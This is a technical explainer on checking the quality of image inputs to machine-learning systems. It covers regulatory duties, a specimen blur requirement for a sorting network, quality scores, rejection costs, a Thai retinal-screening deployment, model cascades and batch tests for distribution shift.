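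Ranges of raw pixel values would not work for images, because a completely black picture is within them. Ranges of measured properties, such as brightness and blur, are more useful. But a domain based on the training data only identifies inputs that resemble that data, so a developer has to measure accuracy as well. The practice most worth copying is stating in the model's documentation where the model applies, so that users do not have to work it out themselves.

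### What the law and standards require in late 2026

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the instructions for these systems to include, "when appropriate, specifications for the input data" or other relevant information about the training and test data (European Commission, *Article 13*). The instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and robustness (copy of Article 13 from the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

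Neither provision sets a limit or names a unit, and "when appropriate" is open to interpretation. The duty to describe foreseeable circumstances may matter more in practice. Blur is foreseeable for almost any camera, so a provider whose sweep has found that blur causes a large drop in accuracy would struggle to justify not mentioning it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

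In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance document that recommends what manufacturers should put in a device's labelling. For inputs, this includes:

- compatible equipment, or a specification for it, and acceptable ways of acquiring the data
- any steps that users must take to prepare the data
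- how the loss of an input could affect performance, where it may prevent the device from producing an output

The draft also recommends listing all known limitations and reporting performance with confidence intervals, including separate results for different data collection equipment. These recommendations are more detailed than Article 13, but they specify inputs mainly by equipment and procedure. A scanner on the approved list can still produce a blurred image if the patient moves, so a manufacturer that has measured a limit for blur should state that limit too.

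The guidance will not be binding even when final. In October 2026, the FDA named finalising it as a priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The engineering organisation IEEE (2025) has published IEEE 2020-2024, a standard for measuring the image quality of automotive cameras, including those that supply pictures to people and those that supply them to computer vision systems. Its main indicators are flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, spatial frequency response (a measure of sharpness), flicker and contrast, according to the *IEEE 2020* page of Imatest, a test-equipment company that helped write the standard.

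The IEEE Standards Association says the standard is meant to provide methods and metrics for consistent measurement and comparison. A carmaker and a camera supplier can use it to agree on what a noise figure means. It can't provide the limit for a particular network, because networks differ too much, as Swingler's tests showed.

### A specimen requirement

A written requirement should let two users measure the same picture and reach the same decision. An instruction such as "use clear, well-lit images" does not define a working range, because the users could disagree about whether a picture is clear.

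It also needs a margin for error in that measurement. The limit of 2.3 pixels allows for sampling error in the sweep, but not for mistakes in estimating the blur of a new picture. Suppose tests on the installed camera show that the estimate is within 0.3 pixels of the true blur 95% of the time. Acting at an estimate of 2.0 pixels then lets through few pictures whose true blur exceeds 2.3. Cameras of the same model can also differ. *How Image Quality Affects Deep Learning and Computer Vision*, a tutorial by Deegan, covers this variation. The developer should therefore check the estimate on each camera, or on enough of them to choose a margin that covers the differences.

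The specimen below is for the invented sorting network. How the system enforces the limit is a separate matter.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Model version | Sorter 3.2 with 16-bit weights and image preparation software 1.4 |
| Required performance | At least 90% accuracy on glass, metal, paper and plastic, using the lower end of a 95% interval |
| Reason for the figure | A wrong sort costs 20 cents and hand sorting costs 2 cents |
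| Property | Width of defocus blur |
| How to measure it | Photograph a printed black-and-white edge beside the belt, at the same distance as the items. Measure the blur in pixels of the model's input, after cropping and resizing |
| Limit | 2.3 pixels |
| Margin | 0.3 pixels for measurement error, so the system acts at 2.0 |
| Evidence | A sweep with 400 labelled photographs per level, none of them from the training set |
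| Other conditions | Lamps at full brightness. In a separate test, blur and dim light together reduced accuracy to 88% |
| Untested conditions | Motion blur, wet items, a dirty lens and other camera models |
| Insufficient evidence | Black plastic, with only 40 photographs per level |
| If a picture misses the limit | Send the item to hand sorting and save the picture |
| If more than 5% miss it in an hour | Stop the belt and refocus the camera |
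| When to repeat the sweep | After any change to the weights, number format, camera or image preparation software |

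## Checking inputs while the system is in use

An input check measures a quality property of each new input and compares it with the limit in the written requirement. For the sorting network, software estimates each picture's blur and accepts the picture if the estimate is 2.0 pixels or less.

When a picture fails the check, the system can ask for a new one, which helps only if the subject is still there and someone can fix the cause. It can also pass the picture to a person, as the sorting company does, or run the network anyway and use the answer more cautiously. The choice depends largely on how quickly the system must act. A clinic can often take a second photograph, but a car can't wait for a person to examine a foggy frame.

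The printed edge beside the sorting belt does not move, so measuring its sharpness can detect a camera that is out of focus but not motion blur on the moving items. Measuring sharpness on the items themselves would detect both, but a plain paper bag has few edges and can look blurred even in perfect focus.

### Choosing a measure

A developer who expects several kinds of damage can use a general quality score. BRISQUE is a common one that needs no undamaged copy of the picture. It first rescales each pixel using its neighbours:

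$$\frac{I - \mu}{\sigma + 1}$$

Here *I* is the pixel's brightness, μ is the average brightness around it and σ measures how much the brightness varies there. Blur, noise and compression each change the distribution of these values. A small model, trained on images with known distortions, converts the distribution into a score from 1 to 100, where lower is better.

In *Threshold-Based BRISQUE-Assisted Deep Learning for Enhancing Crack Detection in Concrete Structures* (2023), Pennada, Perry and colleagues looked for an upper limit on the BRISQUE score of images used by a network that finds fine cracks in concrete. They trained and tested the network on five sets of images, each with a different limit.

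| BRISQUE score | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 360 | 80% |
| Below 55 | 720 | 66% |
| Below 65 | 2,160 | 73% |
| Below 75 | 3,240 | 73% |
| Below 85 | 3,960 | 61% |

The strictest limit gave the best accuracy even though it left the fewest images for training. But these results are not a degradation profile, because each row uses a different trained network and a different test set. To set a limit for one network, a developer would keep that network fixed and measure its accuracy separately on images that score 35 to 45, 45 to 55 and so on.

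Pennada and colleagues then tested the network trained on scores below 45 on photographs of 11 new slabs, cut into small blocks. Removing the blocks that scored 45 or more raised accuracy by 6.9% and the share of cracks found by 15.9%. They do not report how many blocks the check removed, which matters because a crack in a removed block no longer counts as missed. Suppose a network finds 80 of 100 cracks, and a check removes blocks containing 30 cracks, 15 of which the network would have found. The network finds 65 of the remaining 70, so its detection rate rises from 80% to 93%, although it finds 15 fewer cracks. The check improves the inspection only if someone photographs the removed areas again.

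Another option is to train a second network to judge quality. König, Seeböck and colleagues did this for photographs of the retina in *Quality assessment of colour fundus and fluorescein angiography images using deep learning*. Their network rates contrast, focus, illumination, and shadows and reflections, as well as overall quality. Unlike a single score, these separate ratings let a photographer see that the focus is poor and correct it while the patient is still there.

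The network's ratings of overall quality matched a retina specialist's on 91.9% of the colour photographs, and a second human grader's matched on 90.4%. For illumination, the network's ratings matched on only 65.6% and the second grader's on 84.7%, so the network's advice about lighting was much less reliable. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and when König and colleagues left out the 30% of colour results with the highest uncertainty, average accuracy rose from 81% to 87%.

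A quality network also has a working range that the developer has to measure. Its training labels record whether a specialist considers an image good enough, not whether a particular diagnostic network would diagnose it correctly. An error-versus-discard curve for the diagnostic network would show whether the quality scores predict that network's errors.

### Lowering the threshold for pedestrians

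A car's pedestrian detector has to return something for every frame, even a poor one. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, keep the detector running on poor images but make it report pedestrians on weaker evidence. They reason that missing a person is usually worse than braking for nobody. Their system works as follows:

1. Compute twelve measures of the image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness, colour saturation and the shares of very bright and very dark pixels.
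2. Normalise each measure and pass the twelve numbers to a small normalizing flow, the kind of density model described earlier. Kees and colleagues trained it on the same measures from BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving images from the United States.
3. Take the logarithm of the density, *L*, as the quality score. It is high when the combination of measures is common in the training images.
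4. Convert the score into a confidence threshold.
5. Report every pedestrian that the detector finds with a confidence above the threshold.

The formula for the threshold is

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\bigl(0.15\,(L - 33)\bigr)$$

with a maximum of 0.7. An image with a score of 36 or more keeps the normal threshold of 0.7. At a score of 33 the threshold is 0.5, at 30 it is 0.29 and at 25 it is 0.08.

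Density models of whole images often rate blurred pictures as more normal than sharp ones, but this model receives sharpness as a number and can learn which values are usual. Kees and colleagues tested the model's score by adding darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare or a rolling-shutter fault to images at ten strengths. The score responded to all six kinds of damage. When they replaced the twelve measures with features from a ResNet-18, the score did not reliably detect any of them. They used only five images, so the test does not show how often the score would raise a false alarm or miss a fault.

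A low score can also mean an image is merely unfamiliar. Images from a driving simulator scored far lower than the BDD100k test images, with almost no overlap. Some ordinary European road photographs also scored low.

The table shows the effect on two pedestrian detectors. Recall is the share of pedestrians that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct, both averaged over images.

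| Detector | Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Fixed at 0.7 | 0.428 | 0.996 |
| YOLO | Adjusted for quality | 0.474 | 0.984 |
| DETR | Fixed at 0.7 | 0.605 | 0.366 |
| DETR | Adjusted for quality | 0.627 | 0.349 |

For YOLO, recall improved on 377 images, while precision fell on 25 and rose on two. But YOLO would also find more pedestrians if the threshold were lowered on every image, regardless of quality. Kees and colleagues do not compare their system with a lower fixed threshold, so their results do not show that the quality score helped. A fair test would set the fixed threshold so that YOLO has the same precision, 0.984, and then compare recall.

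The setting of 33 is also close to the median score of the training images. About half of those ordinary images therefore get a threshold of 0.5 or lower, so the system acts cautiously much more often than if it responded only to serious damage. Kees and colleagues note that a completely corrupted image would make the system report a pedestrian all the time, and the car would never move. A system like this still needs a limit beyond which it stops using the camera.

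### What rejection costs

Suppose 5% of inputs are too poor, and a check rejects 90% of these but also 10% of the usable inputs. Of 1,000 inputs, 50 are too poor and 950 are usable. The check rejects 45 of the poor inputs and 95 of the usable ones, so about two thirds of the 140 rejected inputs were usable. Of the 860 accepted inputs, 5 are still too poor.

The same check performs very differently when poor inputs are rarer or more common.

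| Inputs that are too poor | Inputs rejected | Usable share of the rejected | Too-poor share of the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 92% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 14.0% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 26.0% | 31% | 2.7% |

The check's value depends on what each mistake costs. In the sorting example, a wrong sort costs 20 cents and hand sorting costs 2 cents. Suppose the network is right on 95% of usable pictures and 60% of poor ones. Using its answer costs an average of 1 cent on a usable picture and 8 cents on a poor one. Rejecting a poor picture and sorting by hand therefore saves 6 cents, while rejecting a usable one wastes 1 cent.

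The check saves 45 × 6 − 95 × 1 = 175 cents per 1,000 items when 5% of pictures are too poor, but loses 45 cents when 1% are. It breaks even at about 1.8%, so a company with a well-maintained camera might do better without the check, or with a looser limit that rejects fewer usable pictures.

Asking for a second picture can reduce mistaken rejections. If the two results were independent, only 1% of usable inputs would fail twice. But in a dim room the second picture will be about as dark as the first, so the results are not independent.

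### Refused images in Thai clinics

Google tested a deep learning system in 11 Thai clinics to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to specialists, who took up to 10 weeks to reply. The system could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, and found a conflict between the system's quality thresholds and the images that clinics with limited resources could produce. The designers had trained the system on high-quality scans and made it refuse images below a certain quality. It refused more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were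 screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

At first, patients whose images the system refused had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a refused image showed no disease, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit it.

These were not silent failures, because the system openly refused to give a result. But the refusals moved work to specialists, and Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. The health ministry's goal was to screen 60% of those people each year, or 2.7 million. If the system turned away a fifth of them, that would mean 540,000 extra referrals a year, or 2,700 for each specialist. (The reported figure counts images, so the share of patients could differ.)

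The refusal rate also does not show how many images were really too poor, because some refusals may have been mistakes. A developer would need specialists to grade the refused images to find out.

The researchers responded by having eye specialists review the refused images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every patient whose image was refused (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary trip and missed work. The quality limit could stay the same because a specialist can sometimes tell that a patient doesn't need a referral from an image the system can't grade.

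*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a trial in Thailand's national screening programme, also had retina specialists check every image as a safety measure. Its analysis covered 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%. The trial referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure includes referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it is not a refusal rate.

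Google's retinal system has since screened more than 200,000 patients worldwide, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. One lesson it lists is that training data should represent the variety of the real world, including in data quality. Training on poorer images may allow a system to reject fewer of them.

### Passing cases to a larger model

A system can also pass hard inputs to a larger model, which is cheaper than having a person review them. In a model cascade, a small model answers when its confidence is high enough and passes the rest on. This saves energy on easy inputs, but it relies on the small model's confidence to identify the hard ones.

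*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tested how a cascade performs when its inputs get worse. In the cascade, a small network passed every image it classified with a confidence below 0.7 to a larger one, a ResNet-18. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the small network alone was right 75% of the time, the large one 94% and the cascade 92%. The cascade's carbon emissions were about 60% of the large network's.

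Noise made the decision to pass on an image much less reliable. Mitra and colleagues score that decision on a scale where 0 is no better than passing on images at random and 1 is ideal. The score fell from 0.69 on clean images to 0.35 under noise. At the mildest noise level, the large network was still right on 84% of images and the small one on 67%, so passing on the right images would have helped. (The study calls this a gap of 27 points, but it is 17.)

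The cascade's accuracy under noise was about 38% to 58%, depending on the severity. Even the top of this range is below the small network's own accuracy at the mildest level. A cascade that chooses better than chance should normally have an accuracy between those of its two networks, so the exact figures are doubtful.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, severe noise reduced both networks to less than 10% accuracy. Passing images to the larger network then did not help, however well the small network selected them.

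Gradual damage caused a less visible failure. Mitra and colleagues used sequences of 30 frames in which the damage built up slowly. On CIFAR-10, the cascade's accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, depending on the damage. Yet the small network passed on fewer images, 34% to 39% compared with 50.5%, and its confidence was above 0.7 more often on the damaged frames than on clean images. The cascade's answers also changed less from frame to frame, so an operator could have mistaken the failure for stability.

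A developer can reduce this risk by measuring input quality before the small model runs. Suppose sweeps show that a small network works up to 1.5 pixels of blur and a large one up to 3. The developer can then use the small network's confidence to route pictures with less than 1.5 pixels of blur, send pictures between the two limits straight to the large network, and send those beyond 3 pixels to a person. For future work, Mitra and colleagues suggest adjusting the confidence threshold when inputs are poor.

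### Checking inputs in batches

Checking each input separately can miss a small change that affects all of them. If a lens slowly drifts out of focus and the average blur rises from 0.8 to 1.6 pixels, most pictures still pass the limit of 2.0. The company could notice the change by tracking the average, and refocus the camera before many pictures fail.

Batch checks compare a group of recent inputs with a reference group from normal operation. Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, apply this idea to a classifier's confidence, which requires no correct labels and no access to the network's internal activations. The developer first records the confidences on a large set of normal images. During use, the software collects the next *m* confidences and computes

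$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_z \bigl|F_{\text{batch}}(z) - F_{\text{normal}}(z)\bigr|$$

where *F*(*z*) is the share of confidences no higher than *z*. It raises an alarm if this largest gap exceeds approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(\alpha/2)}{2m}}$$

where α is the chance of a false alarm that the developer will accept per batch.

For a batch of 100 images and a 1% chance of a false alarm, the software raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 0.16. If 10% of confidences are normally 0.5 or lower, and 30% are that low in the new batch, the gap is at least 0.20, which is enough for an alarm. If 20% are that low, the gap at that point is 0.10, which is too small to raise an alarm with a batch of 100. With a batch of 1,000, the gap has to exceed only 0.05, so the same change would raise an alarm.

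A single confidence contains much less information than a batch. Sun and Lampert tested five networks on photographs of ten kinds of animal that were missing from the networks' training data. They calculated that a test on one confidence at a time could have a detection rate at most 20 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, so with 1% false alarms it could flag at most 21% of the new images. With batches of 1,000 and the same false-alarm rate, KS(conf) detected the change essentially every time.

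Sun and Lampert also damaged ordinary test images and looked for the smallest batch, among the sizes they tried, that raised an alarm in all 10,000 trials. The table gives this batch size for three of the five networks.

| Damage to every image | SqueezeNet | ResNet50 | NASNetAlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Blur at twice that setting | 30 | 50 | 300 |
| Noise of 20 brightness levels | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
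| Brightness cut to a fifth | 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 10% of pixels black or white | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 80% of pixels black or white | 30 | 50 | 1,000 |

NASNetAlarge was the most accurate of the five on clean images, but its confidence changed least, so the test needed more images to detect a problem. When Sun and Lampert gave it only images of random black and white pixels, its average confidence was higher than on real photographs, and it labelled every image "window screen". A test for low average confidence would miss this failure, but KS(conf) detected it with 50 images because it responds to any change in the distribution of confidence values.

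KS(conf) also detects a frozen camera, which sends the same photograph repeatedly. Each copy looks normal, so a check on sharpness or brightness would accept it. KS(conf) detected this repetition with batches of about 30 images.

A batch check has to wait until the batch is full. A belt that carries ten items a second produces 300 pictures in half a minute but needs nearly 17 minutes for 10,000. A clinic that takes 60 photographs a day would wait five days for 300. The belt would also have about 29 false alarms a day if it checked a new batch every half minute with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each. Setting α to 0.01% reduces this to about two a week, but the gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.09 to 0.13, so the check becomes less sensitive.

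A developer can also test quantities other than confidence this way. NASNetAlarge's confidence hardly changed when images had a fifth of their normal brightness, but a batch test on brightness would have detected the dimming much sooner.

Many shifts are much harder to detect than a change that affects every image. Rabanser and colleagues compared several batch tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using a wide range of altered inputs. The best one tested each of a classifier's softmax values separately and corrected for the number of tests. Given 100 images, it detected 47% of the shifts, rising to 70% with 1,000 images and 79% with 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones.

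Detection also depended on the share of images affected. The test detected a shift 64% of the time from 100 images when every image was affected, but only 54% of the time from 1,000 images when one in ten was. This suggests that a company with ten cameras should test each camera separately. If one camera fails, testing 100 pictures from it is likely to detect the fault at least as well as testing 1,000 pictures pooled from all ten.

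As with single unfamiliar inputs, a batch alarm does not mean the model is getting more answers wrong. A delivery of nothing but glass bottles could set off the alarm on the sorting line even if the camera is working properly. Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless case with photographs of objects on a turntable. Their tests correctly detected that the new photographs showed the objects from different angles, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

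To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, they trained a second classifier to tell the new inputs from the old. They then labelled the inputs it most confidently identified as new and measured the original model's accuracy on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. The sorting company could do the same by hand-sorting a few dozen of the most unusual items after each alarm and comparing the results with the network's answers.
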